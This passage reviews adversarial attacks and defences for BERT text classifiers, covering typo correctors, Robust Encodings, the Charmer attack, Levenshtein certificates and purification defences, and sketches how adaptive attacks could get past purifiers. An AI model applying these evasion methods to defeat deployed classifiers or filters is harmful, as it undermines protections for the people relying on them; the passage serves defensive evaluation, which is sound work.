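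Hauser and colleagues tested their own defence with a matched set, since they always gave it the same minimum word similarity as the attack. They first train BERT on texts with randomly replaced words. At prediction time, they make eight rewrites of each text, replacing 40 per cent of the words, and add up the scores. On AG's News, the training reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0 to 52.4 per cent, and the rewriting lowered it to 3.9 per cent. However, they applied the rewriting only to finished adversarial texts, which makes that part of the test static. They acknowledge that an attack on the whole system has yet to be tried, and expect it to be difficult because the random rewriting would disrupt the attacker's search for important words.

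## Spelling correctors and the typos they assume

A synonym attack needs a list of permitted words. Researchers can define the limits of a typo attack more easily, with a few rules such as one change per word and none to its first or last letter. As with synonym sets, the question is whether these rules describe the changes that readers tolerate or the changes that the defence can handle. Removing one rule raised an attack's success rate against a well-known typo defence from 1 to 98 per cent.

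### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Spammers have long used misspellings to get past filters, and an obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before classification. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) built such a corrector in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. Their word recogniser is a small neural network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give it identical input.

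Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser on film reviews with typos added. Its vocabulary has 10,000 words, and about 5 per cent of the words in the test reviews never occurred in the training reviews. They tried three fallbacks for words the recogniser can't identify: passing the word on as typed, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and using a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words from IMDB reviews.

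The attacker may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. A word's first and last letters must stay the same, and the attacker may not change very common words or words of fewer than four letters. The attack tries every permitted typo on the whole system until one flips the label. For two typos, it keeps the most damaging single typo and then tries every permitted typo in the remaining words.

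The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on short film reviews. The last column gives the share of words each corrector got wrong in a separate test, where every word the attacker is allowed to change contained a random typo.

| Defence | Unaltered texts | One typo | Two typos | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | – |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | – |
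| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 11.2 |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed on | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 10.2 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser as fallback | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 6.9 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 10.6 |

The most accurate corrector was not the most robust. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, the number of different corrected texts that typos in one word can produce, divided by the number of typos tried. For BERT, sensitivity was 30.3 per cent when the recogniser left unknown words unchanged, 14.7 per cent when it sent them to the second recogniser and 11.3 per cent when it replaced them with "a". Using "a" causes more errors than using the second recogniser, but it turns every unknown word into the same word, so the attacker has fewer ways to change the classifier's input.

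When the recogniser replaced unknown words with "a", swaps had no effect, because its input does not include the order of a word's inner letters. BERT's accuracy stayed at 88.3 per cent after one or two swaps. Added letters reduced this version's accuracy the most, and a single one lowered it to 78.0 per cent. When the recogniser passed unknown words on as typed, BERT received any swapped letters in them, and two swaps reduced its accuracy from 89.8 to 83.9 per cent. The recogniser had been trained on the same four kinds of typo that the attack used, so this was a re-run test with a matched set.

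### Grouping words that share typos

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaces the trained corrector with a fixed table, much as SEM does for synonyms. The table sorts 100,000 common English words into groups, and the most frequent word in each group represents the group. It matches a typo to the most frequent word it could have come from, then replaces it with that word's representative. Any string that is neither a listed word nor a permitted typo of one becomes a placeholder.

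Grouping words is difficult because different words can share a typo. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt". If the two words are in different groups, an attacker can type "aut" for "aunt" and the classifier will receive the representative of "at". Putting all words that share a typo into one group prevents this, but it creates long chains that put words such as "at" and "about" in the same group because other words link them, even though they share no typo themselves.

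Jones and colleagues' better version accepts a few such leaks in return for smaller groups. Write $\rho(w)$ for the frequency of word $w$ and $B(w)$ for the set of representatives that $w$ and its typos can reach. The stability of a grouping is

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|,$$

which is highest when no typo takes a word out of its group. A second measure, fidelity, falls when several frequent words share a group, since the classifier can no longer distinguish them. The algorithm starts with every word in its own group and keeps merging the pair of groups that most improves

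$$\Phi = \gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab},$$

until no merger helps. They set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which gave the best robustness on a development set.

Their attacker may put one typo in every word, including short ones, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. "The movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 permitted versions. But the table handles each word separately, so the number of different inputs that can reach the classifier is only

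$$\prod_i |B(w_i)|.$$

Suppose "movie" and "miserable" can each reach two representatives and the other two words only one. The classifier can then receive only four inputs, and a tester who tries all four knows the result for all 432 million versions. Testing texts this way gives the exact robust accuracy over the permitted typos, not just an upper bound. On SST-2, 66 per cent of the test sentences had a single possible input. Jones and colleagues counted a text as a failure if it had more than 10,000 possible inputs, as 0.009 per cent of texts did.

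They compared their system with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser, which replaced unknown words with "a". The six test tasks included sentiment, paraphrase and inference between sentences. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| System | Unaltered texts | Under the same search attack | Over all permitted typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | – |
| BERT with the recogniser | 78.2 | 35.3 | – |
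| BERT with Robust Encodings | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

Under the same search attack, accuracy was 73.4 per cent with Robust Encodings and 35.3 per cent with the recogniser. Jones and colleagues give more prominence to 71.3 per cent, the exact and therefore stricter figure for their own system. The search attack is weak because it samples only a few typos for each word. It still came within 2.1 points of the exact result for Robust Encodings, where there is little to search. It probably missed more against the recogniser, which can turn the typos of one word into many different outputs, so the recogniser's true accuracy under attack may be well below 35.3 per cent. Robust Encodings lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 10 points.

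### Lifting one limit at a time

The exact figure covers only the permitted typos. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested both defences with other typos. Their score-based attack, Charmer, tries a space at each position in the text, both between letters and in place of them, to find the 20 positions where a change does the most damage. It then tries deletion and every character in the dataset at those positions, and keeps the most damaging version. On SST-2, it repeats this process up to ten times.

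They rebuilt both defences for BERT and ran Charmer under five limits: no second change to the same word, no change to a word's first character, no change to its last character, no change to words of fewer than four characters, and no characters other than lower-case English letters. Then they lifted one limit at a time, keeping the other four. The table gives Charmer's success rate in per cent. The accuracy under attack can be calculated from these rates and the accuracy on unaltered texts, which was 88.5 per cent with the recogniser and 83.9 per cent with Robust Encodings.

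| Limit lifted | Success, recogniser | Accuracy left | Success, Robust Encodings | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 26.3 | 1.0 | 83.1 |
| Short words | 74.6 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 83.1 |
| Second change to a word | 74.1 | 22.9 | 5.5 | 79.4 |
| Last character | 93.9 | 5.4 | 71.7 | 23.7 |
| First character | 98.6 | 1.3 | 88.9 | 9.3 |
| Lower-case letters only | 99.2 | 0.7 | 98.1 | 1.6 |
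| All five | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Even with every limit in place, the recogniser's accuracy was only 26.3 per cent. This is far below the 68.0 per cent that Pruthi and colleagues measured with two typos, because Charmer may change up to ten words and isn't restricted to neighbouring keys. Robust Encodings resisted almost every attack within the limits, as the exact calculation implies. On the SST-2 sentences that Jones and colleagues tested, no attack within their rules could have succeeded more than about 3 per cent of the time.

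Lifting the lower-case rule did the most damage to both defences, because it let the attacker use spaces and punctuation marks. A space inside a word splits it in two, and both defences then process each half separately. In one successful attack with all limits lifted, the recogniser changed "ch rming" to "cold running". In another, Robust Encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing".

Short words made no difference to Robust Encodings because Jones and colleagues had never excluded them, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues list this limit as common to both defences. The figure of 5.5 per cent for a second change may be too low. A first typo usually leaves the word's representative unchanged, so the score stays the same and does not lead Charmer back to that word. Its greedy search will therefore often miss a second typo that could turn the word into the placeholder. A tester could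 settle this by listing the representatives that two typos in one word can reach.

Charmer broke both defences in a re-run test without being redesigned for either, because it had more characters and positions to choose from.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues see more promise in adversarial training, which doesn't depend on rules about positions. They trained BERT on texts that Charmer had altered by one character. The success rate of a one-character Charmer attack fell from 64.0 to 20.3 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 92.4 to 87.2 per cent. The gain in robustness is much larger than the one Pruthi and colleagues got from adversarial training, but the training and the test used the same attack. TextFooler succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with or without the training.

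### Whether the limits describe readers

Both defence teams base the rule about outer letters on psychological research in which people could still read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stayed in place. This is a good reason to permit inner typos but a weaker reason to exclude outer ones, since a reader who struggles with a completely jumbled word may have no trouble with a single wrong letter at the end.

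Pruthi and colleagues tested whether human readers could still identify the sentiment of reviews with typos. Readers identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. This supports allowing the typos they used, but the check didn't cover the typos they ruled out.

The rule is only a rough guide to whether a typo matters, because it also allows typos that change a word's meaning. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Pruthi and colleagues' attack on a task about pairs of sentences, it changed "likes" to "lies" in one sentence and "seeing" to "sewing" in another, keeping the first and last letters of each word. For "charming", the rule forbids both "charmin", which most readers would understand, and "harming", which they might take for a different word.

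Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attack on a sentence classifier may sacrifice one word if the sentence keeps its meaning. Their measurements give this some support. Against the recogniser, Charmer's successful texts differed from the originals by an average of 1.28 characters without the limits and 2.08 with them. The texts made without the limits also had a higher similarity score from a network that compares sentences, at 0.90 against 0.85. Both measures are automatic, and the 50-review check on texts with split words and outer typos would be better evidence.

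The rule about outer letters therefore has some basis in how people read, but it also suits the recogniser unusually well, because the same research inspired the recogniser's design, which treats the first and last letters as fixed points. The lower-case rule, which excludes spaces, has no such justification. Neither team cites research showing that a space inside a word confuses readers, and TextBugger was already inserting spaces in 2018. The rule seems to reflect what the defences can handle, since the recogniser predicts one word for each word typed and Robust Encodings looks up one word at a time, so neither can repair a split word.

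Jones and colleagues could rebuild their groups to cover typos in outer letters. But "cat", "bat" and "hat" would then share typos, which would tend to make the groups larger and probably reduce accuracy on ordinary texts. Split words would need a different method, because they change the number of words in the text.

### Counting edits instead

A simpler rule limits only the number of edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Hello" and "Haloo" are two edits apart. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this is a proper distance, which is zero only for identical texts and is the same in both directions. The distance treats all characters and positions alike, so a designer can't exclude those a defence handles badly. It is no better at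 tracking meaning, since "charmng" and "harming" are both one edit from "charming".

The number of possible misspelled versions of a sentence depends greatly on which typos are allowed. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) compares its test with earlier work that only allowed replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. Under that rule, an SST-2 sentence had at most 206 versions with one typo. When any single-character edit is allowed, the maximum is 33,742.

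Their method, LipsLev, trains a classifier whose scores can change only by a limited amount per edit. Write $g(x)$ for the correct label's lead over another label on the text $x$, and $G$ for the most that one edit can change this lead. For any altered text $x'$ at a Levenshtein distance of $d(x,x')$,

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le G \cdot d(x,x').$$

If the lead is 2.6 and $G$ is 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.6, so the certificate covers two edits but not three. Calculating the certificate takes one run of the classifier.

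The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version of LipsLev with the highest certified accuracy at one edit on each dataset.

| Data | Unaltered | One edit: Charmer | One edit: all versions tried | One edit: certified | Two edits: Charmer | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.8 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
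| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues could try every version of a text with one edit. Charmer's result was within 0.2 points of the exact figure in every case, so the attack was nearly perfect for single edits. With two edits there are too many versions to try, and the true accuracy on AG's News could be anywhere between 13.9 and 46.5 per cent, too wide a range to be much use.

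The certificates also come with much lower accuracy. On a validation set from SST-2, character-level networks with a single convolutional layer reached 63 to 67 per cent accuracy with LipsLev, compared with 86 to 89 per cent with ordinary training. LipsLev doesn't yet work for BERT, which groups characters into longer units before processing them and has no fixed limit on how much its output can change.

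*AdaptDel* (2025) instead certifies a classifier's label by deleting random parts of the text. It defines edit distance over any chosen combination of deletions, insertions and replacements, so two certificates for the same number of edits may cover different changes.

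## Cleaning text with a masked language model

Purification hides parts of a text, uses a masked language model such as BERT to fill the gaps from the surrounding words, and classifies the result. Unlike a synonym table or a spelling corrector, which can only output words that its designers put in its vocabulary, purification has no fixed list of substitutes for an attacker to obtain. The effective substitution set is whatever the model predicts for a gap in that sentence, so it changes with the rest of the text, including any words the attacker has put there.

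The idea comes from image defences such as DiffPure, whose image generator ideally removes the attacker's changes along with the added noise.

### Masking and refilling

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, make ten copies of each text. In each copy they cover random words with BERT's placeholder and insert extra placeholders between words. The model fills every placeholder, and the classifier's scores for the ten refilled copies are averaged:

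$$S(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} f\big(r(m_i(x))\big),$$

where $m_i$ is the $i$-th random masking, $r$ the refilling and $f$ the classifier. In the full system, one BERT network does both jobs, and its training includes adversarial changes to the word vectors.

The attacks queried the whole system, including the purifier. Li, Song and Qiu describe this as the targeted test defined by Si and colleagues, and they print a review that TextFooler altered while attacking the purifier. On IMDB, the purifier raised accuracy under TextFooler from 2.8 to 51.0 per cent when the attack could choose from 50 candidates per word, and from 20.4 to 81.5 per cent when it could choose from 12. On AG's News, with 50 candidates, it raised accuracy from 19.4 to 34.9 per cent.

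Purification may account for only a small part of the full system's robustness. FreeLB++, which uses adversarial training without purification, scored 45.3 per cent in the same IMDB test with 50 candidates, about six points less than the full system. The printed review also suggests that the classifier is often correct even when the purifier leaves altered words in place. TextFooler had changed "last forever" to "last endless". Only one of the four refilled copies restored "forever", but the classifier labelled all four correctly, with 76 to 81 per cent confidence.

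Li, Song and Qiu found that using more copies did not improve robustness further. They suggest that the extra copies smooth the scores, which lets the attack detect small differences between substitutes. If they are right, some of the measured protection comes from noise in the scores.

### The same votes, reported two ways

In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) use one network to fill in masked words and another to classify the text, and neither needs adversarial training. They make 11 copies of the text, mask 30 per cent of the words in each and fill the gaps. They compare three kinds of output: the averaged scores, each label's share of the votes, and a score of 1 for the winning label with 0 for the others.

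They generated new adversarial texts against every version of the defence, so this was a re-run test. They call it a "transfer" evaluation, which would normally suggest that the texts were old. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack on AG's News. The DeepWordBug attack uses typos.

| Attack | No defence | Averaged scores | Vote shares | Winning label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, 50 candidates | 16.5 | 53.5 | 69.3 | 84.0 |
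| TextFooler, 12 candidates | 29.5 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 85.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 37.1 | 68.9 | 79.2 | 87.8 |

The last two columns describe the same defence. Given the same 11 copies, both versions choose the same label, and they differ only in whether the attacker sees the vote shares. Hiding the shares raised accuracy under TextFooler from 69.3 to 84.0 per cent without making any text harder to misclassify. Gietz and Kalita recognise the problem and call for attacks that work against majority votes.

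Masking also removes less of an attack than the word "purification" implies. If an attacker changes three words, masking hides all three in only about 3 per cent of copies ($0.3^3$) and leaves all three visible in about 34 per cent ($0.7^3$). In most copies, at least one of the attacker's words is therefore still visible when the language model fills the gaps.

Gietz and Kalita also adapt RanMASK's certificate, but some of their published figures are impossible under its condition. When 30 per cent of the words are hidden, a single altered word is visible in 70 per cent of copies, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified. Yet the paper reports a median of one certified word at this masking rate, and even at 10 per cent.

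### Rewriting the text and attacking the rewriter

*RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence, Randomization Masked Language Modeling, that rewrites the whole text. The system first selects about a quarter of the words and replaces half of these with random WordNet synonyms. Most of the other selected words become placeholders or random words. A BERT network then takes the altered text and draws a word for every position from its predicted probabilities. The system does this twice and treats the text as adversarial if the classifier gives the two versions different labels. By default, it skips this check when the classifier's confidence is low, to avoid rejecting ordinary texts.

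Wang, Liu and colleagues re-ran three attacks against each defended model. With BERT on IMDB, RMLM raised accuracy from 1.8 to 54.7 per cent under TextFooler and from 0.7 to 32.5 per cent under BERT-Attack. Turning off the check lowered RMLM's accuracy by about 10 points on average across three datasets and three attacks. Without it, RMLM's accuracy under BERT-Attack on AG's News was 27.2 per cent, below the undefended model's 38.8 per cent, probably because random rewriting gives the attack many chances to get a wrong label by luck.

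The same experiments also tested SEM, the synonym table that had scored 89.3 per cent on IMDB under all three attacks its designers used. This time it scored 12.6 per cent under PWWS, 19.6 per cent under TextFooler and 0.5 per cent under BERT-Attack, which doesn't use the vectors behind SEM's table. The two teams' implementations may differ, but such a large drop strongly supports the suspicion that SEM's original score depended on the attackers' word list.

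Wang, Liu and colleagues then designed an attack on RMLM itself. It extends PWWS by inserting special markers from BERT's vocabulary, such as the placeholder for a hidden word. The rewriting network tends to turn these markers into ordinary words, which can change the meaning of the text before the classifier reads it. For this test, they applied the check to every text, which makes RMLM more robust. The table gives BERT's accuracy and the share of words altered, both in per cent.

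| Data | No defence, PWWS | RMLM, PWWS | RMLM, adaptive attack | Words altered, PWWS | Words altered, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.7 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 44.8 | 84.2 |
| AG's News | 45.1 | 76.3 | 46.4 | 42.5 | 63.4 |
| SST-2 | 23.0 | 44.1 | 18.7 | 27.6 | 51.8 |

On AG's News, the adaptive attack reduced RMLM's accuracy almost to that of the undefended model under PWWS. But this comparison overstates the attack's strength. Few readers would consider a review the same after 84 per cent of its words had been changed, and the undefended model was never tested with the extra markers. An operator could also delete such markers from incoming texts. A stricter test would use ordinary words to steer the rewriting, within a fixed limit on changes.

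### Removing noise inside the network

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, leave the words alone and clean the vectors that the network computes from them. BERT's encoder turns the text into a set of vectors $h$, called its hidden state. During training, a small additional layer receives a noisy version,

$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the noise level $t$ rises. The layer learns to predict $\epsilon$ so that the system can subtract it. At prediction time, DiffuseDef makes ten slightly noisy copies of the hidden state, cleans each in five steps, averages them and classifies the average. The encoder runs only once, so this is cheaper than refilling ten texts.

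The denoiser works on top of a classifier that already has another defence. Adding it to FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 54.7 to 84.5 per cent on AG's News and from 44.2 to 82.1 per cent on IMDB. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed. Li, Zhou and colleagues give separate query counts for each defended model, which indicates that they re-ran the attack on each one. On AG's News, TextFooler averaged 426 queries against FreeLB++ alone and 877 with the denoiser added.

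They argue that the cleaned hidden state makes it harder for an attacker to find vulnerable words, which would hinder TextFooler's word ranking. But an attacker with a copy of the base classifier could rank the words without the denoiser, then test the substitutions on the complete system. If accuracy fell sharply, the denoiser had been protecting the classifier mainly by disrupting the ranking.

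The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy under TextFooler in the four papers. The attacks had different limits, so each defended score is comparable only with the undefended score beside it. MaskPure's scores are for the version that reveals only the winning label, and its IMDB test used 100 reviews.

| Defence | IMDB, no defence | IMDB, defended | AG's News, no defence | AG's News, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
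| Mask-and-fill, 50 candidates | 2.8 | 51.0 | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| RMLM | 1.8 | 54.7 | 39.0 | 81.0 |
| MaskPure, 50 candidates | 0.9 | 64.0 | 16.5 | 84.0 |
| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | 7.7 | 82.1 | 10.2 | 84.5 |

### The missing attack

None of these scores comes from a static test, but re-running TextFooler does not exploit how a purifier works. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) surveyed work up to May 2026 on attacks and defences that use diffusion models, the noise-removing networks behind DiffPure. They discussed three such defences for text classifiers: mask-and-fill purification, DiffuseDef and MaskPure. They found no published attack on any of them that passes gradients back through the purifier.

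The finding is limited in scope because Alotaibi and Ahmed describe their survey as a narrative review, not a systematic one, and do not discuss RMLM. RMLM's adaptive attack doesn't contradict them, because it searches with queries, not gradients. Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested DiffuseDef with T-PGD and SemAttack, two white-box attacks that have access to the network's parameters. This test is close to what Alotaibi and Ahmed call for if the gradients pass through the denoising steps and the attack accounts for the noise. If the gradients come only from the encoder and classifier, the attack bypasses the defence it is supposed to test.

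The survey recommends this test because a similar one succeeded on images. DiffPure cleans an image in many steps, and computing a gradient through all of them normally requires a lot of memory. Kang and colleagues' *DiffAttack* (2023) computes the gradient one segment at a time, which takes less memory. It also pushes the partly cleaned images away from their normal course, instead of targeting only the final label.

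Alotaibi and Ahmed report a resulting fall in accuracy under attack of 20 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *DiffAttack* claims a large improvement over earlier adaptive attacks on the same kind of defence, so these figures probably measure the fall beyond what those attacks caused. If so, earlier adaptive tests had still overstated the defence's robustness.

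### What the test requires on text

A purifier gives the attacker a second way to change the label. An altered word can mislead the classifier directly, or it can change what the language model puts in a gap elsewhere. For example, an attacker might replace "warm" with "mild" in a review containing the phrase "a warm and ___ film". The replacement alone doesn't affect the classifier, but it could lead the language model to fill the gap with a word that changes the label.

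| Word in the gap | Confidence in "positive" | Probability after "warm" | Probability after "mild" |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| long | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Replacing "warm" lowers the confidence in "positive", averaged over the possible refills, from 0.65 to 0.51. If the purifier always uses the most likely word, the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2. An attacker who queried only the classifier without the purifier would see no reason to replace "warm".

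Gradients could help an attacker find such words, but the purifier blocks them when it chooses a word for the gap. If the probability of "funny" falls from 0.60 to 0.55, a purifier that picks the most likely word still outputs "funny". The classifier's score doesn't change, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show that a larger change would make the purifier output "dull".

Wang, Liu and colleagues had to solve this problem to train RMLM's rewriting network together with its classifier. They used a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The network gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and the technique replaces the choice of one word with a weighted blend,

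$$\tilde w = \text{softmax}\big(t(s+g)\big),$$

where $s$ contains the scores, $g$ is random noise and $t$ controls how close the blend comes to a single word. The weights change smoothly with the scores, so gradients can pass through. An attacker could use the same approximation against the defence. A blend is not a word, however, so the attacker would have to treat the gradient as a suggestion and check real words on the real system.

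The attacker's edits present a similar difficulty. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount in the direction of the gradient, but has to replace "warm" with another word in a single step. Some replacements also split into a different number of units, which shifts the positions that the purifier may mask. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024), which proposes rewriting suspicious texts with a large language model, likewise says that the standard image defences do not carry over directly because text is discrete.

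Discrete word choices also help the attacker. If a word has 50 permitted substitutes, the attacker can run all 50 through the purifier without needing a gradient. An audit of a text purifier could therefore use direct search, provided the search covers combinations of words and scores them after the purifier has refilled the masked words. DiffuseDef should be the easiest of the four to attack with gradients, because there is no discrete word choice between its encoder and its classifier.

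Either method has to average over maskings, and each query takes many network runs. MaskPure runs 11 refills and 11 classifications for every candidate text. If TextFooler needs its usual 1,134 queries for a film review and repeats each 16 times, the attack takes about 400,000 network runs. A tester can reduce the number of repeats by masking the same positions in every candidate, so that chance accounts for less of the difference in their scores. The tester should then check the finished texts with new maskings.

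The test also needs fixed limits on how much the attack can change a text's meaning. Without them, the attack can keep altering words until little of the original text is left, as RMLM's adaptive attack did. Li, Zhou and colleagues used the limits from *Searching for an Effective Defender*, so the results of an adaptive attack on DiffuseDef under the same limits would be directly comparable with their published scores.

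### Reliance on ready-made attacks

Mask-and-fill purification, MaskPure and DiffuseDef were all tested with TextAttack. The library makes attacks easy to repeat, but its ready-made attacks are not designed for a new defence. The attacks in the main query-based tests all date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly all are greedy searches that change one word at a time. The three defences can therefore do well against this kind of search without having been tested against a different kind.

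Results also vary between implementations. Wang, Liu and colleagues used another library, OpenAttack, and set no limits on queries or altered words. Their TextFooler attack reduced an undefended BERT to 39.0 per cent accuracy on AG's News. Li, Zhou and colleagues used TextAttack with tighter limits, yet their attack reduced an undefended BERT to 10.2 per cent. RMLM scored 81.0 per cent in the first test and 45.6 per cent in the second. Accuracy under TextFooler is therefore not a fixed measurement, though the two teams may also have configured RMLM differently.

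Newer purification methods need attacks suited to their own mechanisms. PuRE, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, has no masking or refilling. It takes the matrix $X$ of BERT's final word vectors for a text, finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of their size, and removes it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}.$$

If a text had only two word vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1), $v_1$ would be (1, 0), and removing that direction would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes what the two vectors share and keeps their difference. Wang, Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak spots near the decision boundary.

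An attacker would not need to approximate a refill step to attack PuRE. Training already passes gradients through the removal of $v_1$, so an attacker with the model could do the same. The calculation uses some randomness to save time, but the attacker could average it out. The remaining obstacle is turning the gradient into real replacement words, which attackers also face with an undefended BERT.
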